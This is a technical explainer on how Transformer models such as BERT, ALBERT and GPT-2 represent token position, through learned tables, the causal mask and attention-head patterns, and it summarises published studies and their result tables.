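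These grids cannot show a preference for earlier or later positions, because the dot product of two vectors is the same in either order. To see how attention uses the vectors, Wennberg and Henter also computed scores with the trained query and key matrices of ALBERT's first layer. They replaced each word vector with the average over the whole vocabulary, so that only position could affect the scores. The scores again depended mostly on the offset. For the heads they plotted, the curves from five query positions were similar and peaked at short offsets. Some heads gave the highest scores to the previous or next token, others gave high scores to several tokens on both sides, and in some the scores hardly changed with position.

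They then tested how well a rule based only on the offset between tokens could replace the position table. They gave each head a smooth function of the offset with at most 15 trainable numbers, or at most 2,160 for the whole model, compared with 65,536 in the table. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ALBERT scored 83.8 with its table and 78.8 when every position had the same vector. Replacing the table with the functions gave a score of 81.6, recovering a little over half of the drop. They added the functions only after pretraining, so a model trained with them from the start might do better.

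### The helix in GPT-2

The position vectors of the smallest GPT-2 form a helix when plotted along the three directions that hold most of their variance, as Yedidia describes in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*. The shape is clear in eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia plotted and much weaker in GPT-2 XL, the largest. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) found the helix in the vectors that GPT-2's layers pass on, and also credits a 2022 description by Scherlis.

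A helix is a circle with a steady drift, so position s has roughly the coordinates

(r cos θs, r sin θs, cs).

Moving k places along turns the first two coordinates by the angle kθ and adds kc to the third, wherever the move starts. Suppose a head's query-key matrix M turns the circle part of each key forward by k steps and ignores the drift. The position score is then r² cos θ(t − s − k), which peaks k places back. Looking back k tokens is therefore nearly a single rotation, as with one frequency of the sinusoidal encoding, except that the drift adds a shift along a line. The drift can be used to distinguish positions a full turn apart, which share a point on the circle and differ only in the third coordinate.

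Beyond the three directions that contain the helix, the strongest directions in the table also follow waves along the sequence, at different frequencies. The learned table therefore resembles a small set of sinusoids, with most of its variance in the low-frequency ones.

### Recency in GPT-2's first layer

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out exactly what these vectors contribute to the first layer of the smallest GPT-2. Their formula has six terms instead of four because GPT-2 adds a trained constant vector to each query, and this constant interacts with both the key's word and the key's position. The formula also includes the rescaling by layer normalisation.

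In the two heads that Kamoda and colleagues discuss most, the term from the constant and the key's position rises almost in a straight line along the text. It does not depend on the query, yet under a causal mask it acts as a distance penalty:

1. Suppose the term adds cs to the score of the key at position s.
2. For a query at t, cs = ct − c(t − s).
3. The part ct is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax.
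4. What remains is −c(t − s), a penalty that grows in proportion to distance, as in ALiBi.

Each step back from the query divides the attention weight by e^c. Without the mask, the same term would shift every query's attention towards the end of the text.

The position-position term oscillates but is also high for nearby tokens. Together, the two terms concentrate attention on the nearest tokens, and the oscillations almost disappear after the softmax. Kamoda and colleagues checked this prediction on web text, with the query at position 500, and it matched one of the two heads. The other head attended mostly to the query's own token, because its word-word term is much higher for identical words. The mixed terms between words and positions contributed little, as Ke and colleagues also saw in BERT.

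Kamoda and colleagues also offer an explanation for the odd last row of the table, which had puzzled Yedidia. Under the causal mask, the vector at the last position can affect only the output at that position, which predicts the 1,025th token. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and they suspect that training never scored this prediction. If so, the last row never received an update from the prediction error.

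The position part of a score multiplies each key's attention weight by a factor. These factors, scaled to add up to 1, form the head's positional kernel. In the first layer, the kernel is the attention the head would give to a text made of one word repeated. The kernels of GPT-2's first layer keep roughly the same shape when the query's word changes, and they move along the text with the query, so they are close to shift-invariant. Three of the twelve heads have kernels limited to the last few tokens, seven have kernels that fall off slowly, and two attend almost evenly to all the tokens so far.

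Six of the slow heads share a kernel that decays exponentially over about 50 tokens, according to *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*. Together they output roughly an unordered list of the words in that stretch. A straight-line term produces this kind of kernel. Much of the first layer therefore uses the position table to find which tokens are recent, and only a few heads use it to locate near neighbours.

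### How previous-token heads find the previous token

Learned position vectors can support a head very similar to the ideal previous-token head. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines a two-layer model that has attention but no feed-forward networks. With only position vectors as input, one first-layer head gives its highest score to the previous token, followed by nearly equal scores for the current token and the token two places back. A rotation by one step would produce this pattern, because it makes the score symmetric around the previous token instead of the current one.

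Another head in that layer attends most to the token two places back. With position vectors alone, it gives that token 59% of its attention, the previous token 28% and the token three places back 10%. In normal use, word vectors make both heads' attention less concentrated. The first head also fails at the start of the text, where its position scores do not direct the second token's attention to the first.

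GPT-2's clearest previous-token heads are in later layers and work differently. A slow helix is poorly suited to picking out one token by its peak. If a full turn took 500 positions and r were 1, the ideal cosine score of the previous token would exceed its neighbours' by only 0.00008. The sine part of the same wave changes by about 0.0126 from one token to the next, 159 times as much. It has no peak nearby, but it clearly ranks neighbouring tokens by position.

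One previous-token head in GPT-2's third layer relies on a ranking of this kind. Its scores rise steadily towards later tokens, and two further effects turn this into attention to the previous token:

1. The causal mask removes everything after the current token, which would otherwise score highest.
2. The head gives a low score to any token that matches the current one, so the current token itself drops out.
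3. The highest remaining score is usually that of the previous token.

The second effect depends on the words, so the method fails when the same token occurs twice in a row. It also would not work in a bidirectional encoder, where the later tokens would outweigh the earlier ones.

These heads do not need every row of the table to be distinct. Replacing each group of ten neighbouring rows by their average leaves the main previous-token heads almost unchanged, and GPT-2 still completes a repeated phrase with over 99% confidence. The averaged rows still give the rough position, so this does not mean that GPT-2 can do without the table, and performance starts to suffer with groups of 50 to 100. The exact position within a group of ten comes from earlier attention, which the causal mask makes different at every position.

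The third-layer heads use a position signal that earlier layers have changed. Averaging this signal in groups of ten just before a third-layer head severely disrupts that head's attention pattern.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, traced part of this rewriting to five heads, four in the second layer and one in the third. A linear function of the current position's row in the table explains more than 60% of the variation in these heads' output. Three of the heads attend mainly to the first token, whose value vector is the same for every query. Their attention to it changes smoothly with the query's position, so the strength of their output indicates that position.

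Most of this output lies outside the directions that the original table uses, so GPT-2 has a second position code. Adler and colleagues removed the second code from the five heads' outputs and left the table unchanged. The loss on the next token rose by 0.0117, compared with 0.0003 when they removed the same directions from other second-layer heads. Attention changed most in the third layer. The loss rose most for predictions of numbers, by 0.028. Adler and colleagues propose that later heads can read the new code more easily because it contains almost no word information, but they label this as interpretation.

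A head in GPT-2's fifth layer picks out the previous token far more precisely than earlier heads do. It gives that token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined, compared with about twice as much for a fourth-layer head, and its scores peak there. Averaging the position signal just before the fifth layer hardly affects this head, but stopping every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers disrupts it. The head therefore seems to combine information that the less precise heads have already copied from the previous token, and to need little from the position code itself.

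This head also affects GPT-2's predictions. In one prompt with a repeated list of words, GPT-2 gave "turtle" a 99% probability of being the next word. Redirecting the head's attention so that "pirate" appeared to follow the current word, and doubling the head's output, raised the probability of "pirate" to 65%. Without the doubling, the probabilities hardly changed, which suggests that other heads provide the same information.

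### Why GPT-2's positions are more exact

Wang and Chen explain the difference between the tables by what the models are trained to predict. BERT predicts missing words from the text on both sides, so nearby words may be enough. GPT-2 predicts from earlier text only and may need more precise positions. Wang and Chen inferred this from the finished tables, then tested it by giving new language models only every fourth row of a table. This keeps the rows in order, but neighbouring tokens no longer get neighbouring rows. They tested the encoders' tables in models with BERT's design and GPT-2's table in models with GPT-2's design, with all other weights starting at random. The results are perplexities, so lower is better.

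| Table | Wikitext-2, every row | Wikitext-2, every fourth row | Wikitext-103, every row | Wikitext-103, every fourth row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 147.93 | 198.61 | 12.45 | 323.12 |
| RoBERTa | 157.98 | 199.13 | 12.61 | 14.44 |
| GPT-2 | 172.97 | 171.20 | 25.83 | 25.74 |

The encoders got worse and GPT-2 did not, as expected from the explanation. But the texts were 128 tokens long, so taking every fourth row also brought in BERT's poorly trained rows beyond 128. These rows may be the main reason BERT's perplexity jumped to 323, since RoBERTa's rose by less than 2 on the same text. GPT-2 also differs in having a causal mask, which provides information about order however the rows are spaced.

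Wang and Chen compared the tables more fairly by testing them all in the same architecture. When they initialized a one-layer text classifier with each table, average accuracy over six tasks was 78.7% with BERT's, 78.9% with RoBERTa's, 79.7% with GPT-2's and 79.8% with sinusoids, compared with 78.0% for random vectors. In translation, with the same table in encoder and decoder, BERT's scored 35.94 BLEU and GPT-2's 35.80. The average sentence had only 12 words, so most of the test used rows that BERT had trained well. On unusually long sentences, GPT-2's table scored 25.12 and BERT's 23.60. GPT-2's more regular table seems to help mainly with longer texts.

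The prediction task is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa fills in missing words too. Its average error in position was 6, compared with 34 for BERT, so most of the difference between BERT and GPT-2 disappears without any change of task. Wang and Chen suspect the size of the training batches. They trained a simplified RoBERTa with BERT's batch size, and its similarity map looked like BERT's, except that it lacked the break at 128. That model also trained on shorter texts, so batch size may not be the only cause. The amount of feedback could also matter, though this is conjecture, since GPT-2 learns from a prediction at every position and BERT only from the few words it has to fill in.

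Models trained to predict the next word do not all learn position vectors like GPT-2's. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, compared position vectors across several families of these models. In GPT-2, the similarity between two position vectors rises and falls in regular waves as the distance between the positions grows. Among Meta's OPT models, the one with 350 million parameters has the same waves, but the smaller and larger ones do not. Luo and Love also examined three Galactica models, which Meta trained on scientific papers. In the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, similarity comes closer to a simple decline. Luo and Love found no clear explanation for the waves and leave open whether the waves are useful or an accident of training.

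One conjecture is that the helix results from layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a common size. Vectors on a straight line would make looking back even simpler, because every step would be the same shift. But keeping 1,024 positions well apart on a line would require some very long vectors, and layer normalisation would erase most of the differences in length. A helix keeps neighbouring positions apart with shorter vectors. This would explain a curve of some kind, but not why models as similar as those in the OPT family differ.

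## How the causal mask gives GPT a direction without position vectors

Some of GPT-2's previous-token heads work only because the causal mask hides the later tokens, which would otherwise score highest. More generally, the mask gives GPT a direction because a query can attend only to its own token and earlier ones. The 2025 survey *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* lists masking and position vectors as the two common ways to make a Transformer sensitive to order.

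The causal mask hides later tokens, so a score that is equal for offsets k and −k does little harm in GPT. But the mask does not directly indicate how far back a token is, or which of two earlier tokens came first. Without position vectors, a model needs at least two layers to use the order of the earlier tokens.

### One layer ignores the order and a second recovers it

Take a model with a causal mask, no position vectors and a single layer. Its output at the last token is the same for every order of the tokens before it:

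1. The last token may attend to every token, so the mask removes nothing from its row of scores.
2. Its query depends only on its own word, and each earlier token's key and value depend only on that token's word.
3. Reordering the earlier tokens changes the order of the terms in the softmax and in the weighted average, but not their sums.
4. The rest of the layer processes the last position separately, so its output doesn't change either.

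GPT predicts the next token from the last position's output, so a one-layer version without position vectors would make the same prediction after "dog man bites" as after "man dog bites". Irie (2025) points out in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* that such a layer is still somewhat sensitive to order, because swapping the first two words changes the outputs at earlier positions.

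Without a mask, adding layers does not help, because the permutation proof applies to any number of layers. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (Zuo and Guerzhoy, 2024) gives the example of "123+456=" and "321+546=", which contain the same characters and both end with "=". An unmasked model would continue both the same way, although the answers are 579 and 867.

With a mask, a second layer can use the differences at earlier positions. This example uses the earlier word vectors, with "dog" at (1, 0), "man" at (0, 1) and "bites" at (1, 1). Both layers use the identity for M and for the values, and the model has no residual connections or feed-forward networks.

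| Output | "dog man bites" | "man dog bites" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first token | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| Layer 1, second token | (0.27, 0.73) | (0.73, 0.27) |
| Layer 1, "bites" | (0.79, 0.79) | (0.79, 0.79) |
| Layer 2, "bites" | (0.70, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.70) |

The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector contains information from only the first noun, while the second token's vector mixes both nouns. When the second layer averages these vectors, the first noun contributes more. The output at "bites" therefore depends on the order of the nouns.

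Irie concludes that with two or more masked layers, a change at one position alters the outputs at all later positions. This can't hold for every choice of weights, since a model whose value vectors are all zero would ignore the context. The claim is better read as describing what the architecture allows.

*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) compares one and two masked layers on the task of following strings of brackets in which a reset symbol cancels everything before it. Without position vectors, one layer got 38.9% right on strings longer than those in training, and two layers got 99.2%. Adding position encodings to the one-layer model did not help (37.9%), so the lack of position information was not its only problem. In a single layer, the reset symbol's key and value cannot depend on the brackets it has to cancel.

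### Computing a position from the mask

A masked model can also work out position numbers. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that one layer is enough if the text begins with a special start token:

1. One entry of every word vector is 1, and the head computes its keys from this entry alone. All keys are then equal, and so are all scores.
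2. At position t the mask leaves t tokens, so each gets a weight of 1/t.
3. Another entry is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. The head uses this entry as its value.
4. The weighted average is therefore 1/t.
5. A wide enough feed-forward network turns 1/t into t.

If the start token comes before "dog bites man", the head outputs 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. This is consistent with the one-layer limit, because reordering the words after the start token leaves these numbers unchanged. The layer computes the number of tokens so far but not the order of the words.

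Their second theorem shows that any later layer can compute relative distance from these numbers. If the query at position t contains the entries (1, −t) and the key at position s contains (s, 1), their dot product is s − t, a penalty that grows with distance, as in ALiBi. The feed-forward network can also write other functions of t, so in principle a model could compute its own sinusoids in the first layer and use the previous-token rotation in the second.

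This construction needs more precision to tell neighbouring positions apart further along the text, because the difference between 1/t and 1/(t + 1) shrinks from about 0.009 at position 10 to about 0.000001 at position 1,000. The theorem doesn't establish how wide the feed-forward network must be to do this, or whether training would produce such weights.

Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020), in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling*, prove that a Transformer with masks but no position vectors can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Their construction tracks each symbol's share of the tokens so far. After "a b", both shares are ½. If the next symbol is "a", its share rises to ⅔ and that of "b" falls to ⅓, so the change identifies the newest symbol. The proof assumes unlimited precision and attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring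 tokens. It also needs both an encoder and a decoder, and Bhattamishra and colleagues warn that masks and position vectors may not be equally powerful in single-stack models such as GPT-2.

### When every token is the same

The head that computes 1/t needs a start token that differs from the rest. Without one, a text that repeats a single token defeats the mask completely:

1. Every position starts with the same vector, so every position has the same value.
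2. The attention weights add up to 1, so any weighted average of identical values is that same value.
3. Every position therefore leaves the layer with the same vector, and the argument repeats in the next layer.

Adding more layers doesn't help. Rotary encoding and ALiBi don't help either, because they change only the attention weights. Sinusoidal vectors and learned position tables avoid the problem because they also affect the values.

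*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* tests this with strings that contain only the letter "a". The model has to track whether the number of letters so far is odd or even. The models have no residual connections, and a string counts as correct only if every prediction in it is right.

| Position information | Lengths seen in training | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|
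| Mask only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard absolute encoding | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Relative encoding | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Learned table | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| cos πt | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The last encoding alternates between −1 and 1, which is what the task needs, and the learned table came to resemble it. Giving each position a different vector was not enough, since the standard absolute encoding does this and did hardly better than the mask alone.

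Ordinary text rarely consists of one repeated token, and many models receive a start token anyway. The software for Llama and Mistral adds one automatically, while Qwen's does not. Without a start token, any first token that differs from the later ones can serve the same purpose.

### Models trained without position vectors

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained GPT-style models with about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, reversing, sorting and adding. They compared models without position encoding to models with sinusoids, rotary encoding, ALiBi or the relative encoding of the T5 model, which adds to each score a trained number that depends on the distance. For most tasks, the training examples had lengths up to 20 and the test examples up to 40.

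At training lengths, nearly all the models were close to perfect on most tasks. At greater lengths, the models without position encodings ranked best overall, followed by those with T5's encoding. ALiBi came in the middle, and sinusoids and rotary encoding did poorly. A sinusoidal model receives unfamiliar position vectors beyond its training length, which can't happen in a model that has no position vectors.

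They also compared attention patterns between models. Models without encodings had patterns most similar to those of models with T5's encoding, and least similar to those of models with sinusoids or rotary encoding. This suggests that training favoured relative distance, as in the second theorem, but different computations can produce similar patterns.

A later test used models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on program code in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The table shows their perplexity on the last tokens of files 1,750 to 2,000 tokens long, with different amounts of preceding text.

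| Context length | No encoding | ALiBi | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.002 | 2.966 | 2.929 |
| 1,024 | 2.436 | 2.480 | 2.390 |
| 1,200 | 2.397 | 2.487 | 3.098 |
| 1,400 | 2.399 | 2.595 | 248.698 |
| 1,600 | 4.581 | 4.114 | 2,054.099 |

The model without position encodings still worked somewhat beyond its training length, where the rotary model failed completely. Within the training length, the rotary model was slightly ahead, though Kazemnejad and colleagues describe the three models as similar. Removing position encodings also raised perplexity in the Gemma experiment described earlier. The mask can therefore replace a position encoding, but the model may predict ordinary text slightly less well.

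Irie traces the discovery to a 2019 study in which language models with 12, 24 and 42 layers performed better without sinusoidal position vectors. Two studies from 2022 found that models did slightly worse without position vectors. In the 2019 models, the first layer attended mainly to the current token, and the second spread its attention evenly over the context, as the head that computes 1/t does.

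Zuo and Guerzhoy trained a six-layer model on three-digit addition, which depends on the place of every digit. It averaged 99.59% accuracy without position vectors and 100% with a learned table of them. They then removed the residual connections from the fourth layer. The model with the table still reached 99.75%, but the one without it fell to 69.13%. They suspected that residual connections help preserve position information, but found no definitive evidence. Removing these connections can also make training fail for other reasons.

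*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports that a masked model without position vectors learned to favour the start of a sequence when the training data rewarded this, but did not learn to favour the end when the data rewarded that instead. The paper concludes that the mask creates a bias towards early positions and doesn't act as a full position encoding. This agrees with 1/t becoming less precise at later positions, but a bias towards the start could not by itself produce nearly perfect addition. What a model learns from the mask probably depends on the task and the training.

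### Traces of position in the vectors

A masked layer gives neighbouring positions similar vectors even before training. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, explain this by the overlap between contexts. A short calculation makes it exact for a head that attends evenly to values that all have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another:

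1. The output at position t is the average of the first t values, and its length is 1/√t.
2. The outputs at positions s and t, with s earlier, share s values, and their dot product is 1/t.
3. Dividing by both lengths gives a cosine similarity of √(s/t).

Positions 10 and 11 have a similarity of 0.95, and positions 10 and 20 have a similarity of 0.71. But positions 100 and 110 also have a similarity of 0.95, because similarity depends on the ratio of the positions. The signal is therefore not shift-invariant, and it becomes less precise later in the text.

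Zuo and colleagues measured how often a position's vector was more similar to the vector of the nearer of two earlier positions than to that of the farther one. For plain word vectors, this happened 47% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance. After one masked layer, it happened 97% to 99% of the time in untrained models and 80% to 95% in trained ones. Untrained models have small weights, so their attention scores are nearly equal and their attention is nearly even, as in the calculation. The pattern disappeared when the starting weights were unusually large.

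The shrinking length 1/√t could also indicate position, as Chi and colleagues proposed in 2023. In the trained models, however, the lengths were ordered much less regularly than the similarities, and in one example the last layer reversed their order. Zuo and colleagues say only that later layers could in principle recover positions from the similarities.

The mask also affects models that already have a position encoding. Suppose a rotary head's score depends only on the offset and falls by ln 2 with each step back. Before the softmax division, the current token counts for 1, the previous one for ½, the one before that for ¼, and so on. At position 2 these values sum to 1.5, so the previous token gets a weight of 0.33. Its weight is 0.29 at position 3 and approaches 0.25 far into the text. The attention weights therefore depend on absolute position near the start, although the scores do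 not.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for this effect in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They measured how much absolute position improved a prediction that already had a separate value for every offset. Removing the mask reduced this improvement to 9–35% of its original size. Most of the effect was in the first five positions, as the calculation suggests. They attribute the rest to position information in the vectors that pass between layers.

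These figures don't cleanly isolate the effect of the softmax sum. Removing the mask from a trained model without retraining it changes all of its later vectors. Ruscio and colleagues' formula for their measure also uses scores from before the softmax, which a head's own softmax sum cannot affect. If they computed it that way, the reduction reflects what the mask did in earlier layers.

GPT therefore gets information about order from the causal mask as well as from its position vectors, and it could still detect direction even if the dot products of those vectors were perfectly symmetric. The symmetry argument matters mainly for bidirectional encoders. BERT, for example, has no causal mask, so it can learn whether one token comes before or after another only from its position vectors.

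### Symmetric matrices and dominant columns

Saponati and colleagues attribute the greater symmetry of encoders' query-key matrices to bidirectional training. Each time token j helps predict token i, training adds a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ to the query-key matrix M. In bidirectional training, i and j can each help predict the other, and if their effects are similar, the two additions sum to a nearly symmetric matrix. Next-word training makes only one of these additions. They argue that tokens in next-word training serve as context more often than as targets, which makes unusually long columns more common in M than unusually long rows.

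The argument for symmetry applies to only part of BERT's training. BERT predicts about 15% of the tokens in a text, so most pairs of tokens contribute to the updates in only one direction or not at all. Saponati and colleagues estimate the symmetric share of the updates at about 25% for common masking rates.

They use two scores to compare models:

- The symmetry score splits M into a symmetric part (M + Mᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part (M − Mᵀ)/2. It subtracts the sum of squared entries of the second from that of the first and divides by that of M. The result is 1 for a symmetric matrix and −1 for an antisymmetric one.
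- The directionality score is (r − c)/(r + c), where r is the total length of all unusually long rows and c is the same for columns. It is −1 if only columns are unusually long and 1 if only rows are.

The paper prints the first formula with an extra factor of 2, which conflicts with its stated range of −1 to 1 but does not change how the models rank. The table gives medians over each model's layers.

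| Model | Training | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | bidirectional | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT-base | bidirectional | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | bidirectional | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ALBERT-base | bidirectional | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| ModernBERT-base | bidirectional | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT | next word | 0.07 | −0.18 |
| GPT-2 | next word | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL | next word | 0.12 | −0.23 |
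| Llama 2 7B | next word | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | next word | 0.00 | −0.58 |

The next-word models are less symmetric and generally have more dominant columns. Saponati and colleagues found the same two differences when they trained a 12-layer model in both ways, so differences between model families are not the only cause. But ModernBERT is barely more symmetric than GPT-2, and BERT-tiny has stronger column dominance than any next-word model in the table.

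Each column of M multiplies one entry of the key's input vector, so a column with a large norm gives that entry an especially large effect on the score. If the entry describes the word and not its position, the effect is the same whether the key comes before or after the query, so "directionality" here does not mean left versus right.

We can learn little from the symmetry and directionality scores about whether a head favors earlier or later tokens. For example, the matrix R₁ of the width-8 previous-token head gives the previous token a much higher attention score than the next one. But all the rows and columns of R₁ have length 1, so its directionality score is 0. Its symmetry score, the average of cos 2ω over the four frequencies, is 0.64, which is higher than BERT-base's.

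Adding the matrices of several heads can hide direction completely. Saponati and colleagues compute M for a whole layer, and this M is the sum of the heads' matrices. If one head attends to the previous token through R₁ and another attends to the next token through the reverse rotation, their sine parts cancel. The sum then has the block (2 cos ω)I for each frequency and a symmetry score of exactly 1, although each head clearly distinguishes the previous token from the next.

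## What trained bidirectional encoders do with left and right

Adding up the query-key matrices of a layer can hide a preference for one side, but the attention weights of individual heads reveal it. In encoders trained for translation, some heads attend almost entirely to the previous token and others to the next one. BERT's first layer as a whole gives earlier and later tokens nearly equal attention. These findings are compatible because opposite preferences cancel in an average over heads.

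### Heads that attend to one neighbour

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained Transformers to translate English into Russian, German and French, using 2.5 million sentence pairs for each language. They call a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In every positional head they found, that position was one place before or after the current token, and the largest weight averaged more than 0.8.

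These models almost certainly used sinusoids. The paper doesn't specify the position encoding, but it follows the base Transformer's setup, including the number of layers and heads.

Weights this large are hard to reconcile with mirror symmetry. If position affected a head's scores only through distance, both neighbours would get the same position score, and neither could receive more than half of the attention unless the words made their total scores differ. The words could do this at some places in a sentence, but to produce these weights they would have to favour the same side at nine tokens out of ten.

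The models also depend on these heads. Voita and colleagues traced predictions back through the network to estimate how much each head contributed, and the positional heads were largely the ones that contributed most. They then put a trainable gate on each of the encoder's 48 heads and continued training with a penalty that pushed the gates shut. For English to Russian, 10 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, 4 heads stayed within 0.25. The last gates to close were those of positional heads and heads that follow grammatical relations.

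Some of the grammatical heads may also use whether a word is to the left or right. Voita and colleagues mention heads that attend both from subjects to their verbs and from verbs to their objects. In English, the attended word is usually to the right in both cases. The best head for finding a verb's object was correct 78% of the time, compared with 41% for a rule that always picks the most common offset. This head clearly uses more than a fixed offset, but it could be recognising suitable words without using which side they are on.

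Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, found similar heads in an English-to-German model of the same size. Three heads put a median of 93.5% of their attention on the previous token, and one put about 95% on the next token. That last head must be in the encoder, since the decoder's mask hides later tokens. The other three could be in the encoder or the decoder. When a token gets 93.5% of the attention, its score exceeds that of any other token by at least 2.7, more than the 2.2 needed for a nine-to-one preference.

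### Replacing learned heads with fixed ones

If a translation encoder mainly needs information from each token's neighbours, it should work about as well when its attention weights are fixed on those neighbours. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) tested this by removing queries and keys from self-attention. Half of the encoder's heads had a fixed bell curve of weights centred on the previous token, and the other half had one centred on the next token. A head centred on the previous token gave that token a weight of 0.40, the current token 0.24 and the next token 0.05. In the decoder, the curves were centred on the previous and current tokens. The decoder's attention to the encoder remained trainable.

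On six smaller translation tasks, the fixed model's scores ranged from 0.7 BLEU below the ordinary Transformer's to 0.4 above. On two larger tasks, it scored 0.5 lower (English to German) and 1.2 lower (English to French). For English to Romanian, a model with no self-attention scored 27.0, the fixed model 32.9 and the ordinary one 33.0. Fixed attention to nearby tokens therefore gave almost all of the six-point gain from ordinary self-attention.

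In a more direct test of left and right, You and colleagues made all the heads in the lowest and highest encoder layers of a five-layer model attend to the left, while the three middle layers still attended in both directions. The score fell from 30.3 to 28.1. Part of this loss may come from duplicate heads, because two heads with the same weights in one layer gather less information than two different ones.

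In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) fixed seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer. These heads attend to the current token, the previous token, the next token, the rest of the left context, the rest of the right context, the start of the sentence, and the end of the sentence. With 2.9 million training sentences, the model scored 24.63 for English to German, compared with 25.02 for the ordinary model, and 30.61 for German to English, compared with 30.99. Fixing the eighth head as well made almost no difference.

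They also turned off one pattern at a time in the trained models, across all encoder layers. The table gives the resulting change in BLEU.

| Disabled head | English–German | German–English | Vietnamese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −3.05 | −3.26 | −3.04 |
| Next token | −2.08 | −1.36 | −2.15 |
| Rest of left context | −1.42 | −2.85 | −3.09 |
| Rest of right context | −0.47 | −0.66 | −0.77 |
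| Current token | +0.12 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Learned head | −0.58 | −0.78 | +0.36 |

The models relied on both sides, but more on the left. These losses are probably larger than they would be for a model trained without the disabled head, which could have adapted to its absence.

With little training data, fixed heads were clearly better than learned ones. They raised the score from 26.15 to 29.16 for Vietnamese to English, which had 133,000 sentence pairs. With 11.5 million German and English pairs, they lowered it by 0.2 in one translation direction and 0.6 in the other. An ordinary encoder can apparently learn to use neighbouring tokens, but it needs a lot of text to do so.

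Both studies use separate heads for left and right context, so the model receives the two separately. Neither study tried heads that give the left and right neighbours equal weight. The results show that a translation encoder needs context from neighbouring tokens, but not how much it gains from distinguishing left from right.

### Attention to a repeated word

Wang and colleagues also used their test with one repeated word to check whether tokens attend more to one side than the other. For tokens up to 20 places apart, they averaged the first layer's attention over heads and words, then divided the attention to tokens on one side by the attention to tokens on the other.

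The paper's reported ratios must be attention to earlier tokens divided by attention to later ones. This conflicts with its description of the ratio as forward to backward and with its printed formula, which divides later by earlier. But the paper reports an infinite ratio for GPT-2, which cannot attend to later tokens, and the printed formula would give zero. The text also interprets ratios above 1 as more attention to preceding tokens.

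For BERT's learned position table the ratio was 1.19, so 54% of this attention went to earlier tokens. For a BERT with fixed sinusoids it was 1.03, or 51%. Even this small excess may not come from the sinusoids, because a BERT with no position vectors had a ratio of 1.01. Without position vectors, the ratio should be exactly 1 if every token is the same, so the special tokens at the start and end of the input probably explain the difference.

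Wang and colleagues conclude that BERT models with absolute position vectors show no awareness of direction, and they suggest that such models have difficulty expressing it through their query and key matrices. One of their measurements is evidence against this conclusion. A translation encoder with fixed sinusoids had a ratio of 0.81, so 55% of its attention went to later tokens. BERT with its learned table was about as far from balance, but it gave more attention to earlier tokens.

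The translation model used sinusoids throughout its training, while BERT used them only for its last seven passes through the data. BERT's near balance may reflect this late replacement more than any property of sinusoids.

### What an average over heads can hide

A ratio close to 1 doesn't show that the heads treat left and right alike. Voita and colleagues found some heads that attend to the previous token and others that attend to the next, and these would partly cancel in such an average.

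A moderate ratio can also come from a single one-sided head. BERT's first layer has twelve heads. If eleven were balanced and one attended only to earlier tokens, the total attention would divide 6.5 to 5.5 between earlier and later tokens, a ratio of 1.18, which is almost the value for BERT's table. Twelve heads that each attended slightly more to earlier tokens would produce the same ratio.

Heads that respond mainly to words also bring the average closer to balance. Voita and colleagues found that the most important first-layer head in each of their translation models attends to the rarest words in the sentence. If all the words are the same, such a head would presumably spread its attention evenly. The repeated-word test also covers only the first layer, while later layers receive vectors that already contain information from neighbouring tokens.

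### Does a side preference go with better scores?

Wang and colleagues compared the ratio with performance on GLUE and on SQuAD, a test in which a model searches a passage for the answer to a question. The relative encodings in the table add a vector for the signed offset to the keys and values, which directly gives the model information about whether one token is to the left or right of another.

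| Position encoding | Earlier-to-later ratio | GLUE average | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 1.19 | 82.2 | 89.44 |
| Fixed sinusoids | 1.03 | 80.5 | 89.45 |
| Learned relative vectors | 1.19 | 81.7 | 90.50 |
| Relative sinusoids, learned frequencies | 1.32 | 82.2 | 90.45 |
| Absolute and relative sinusoids, learned frequencies | 1.67 | 81.4 | 90.49 |

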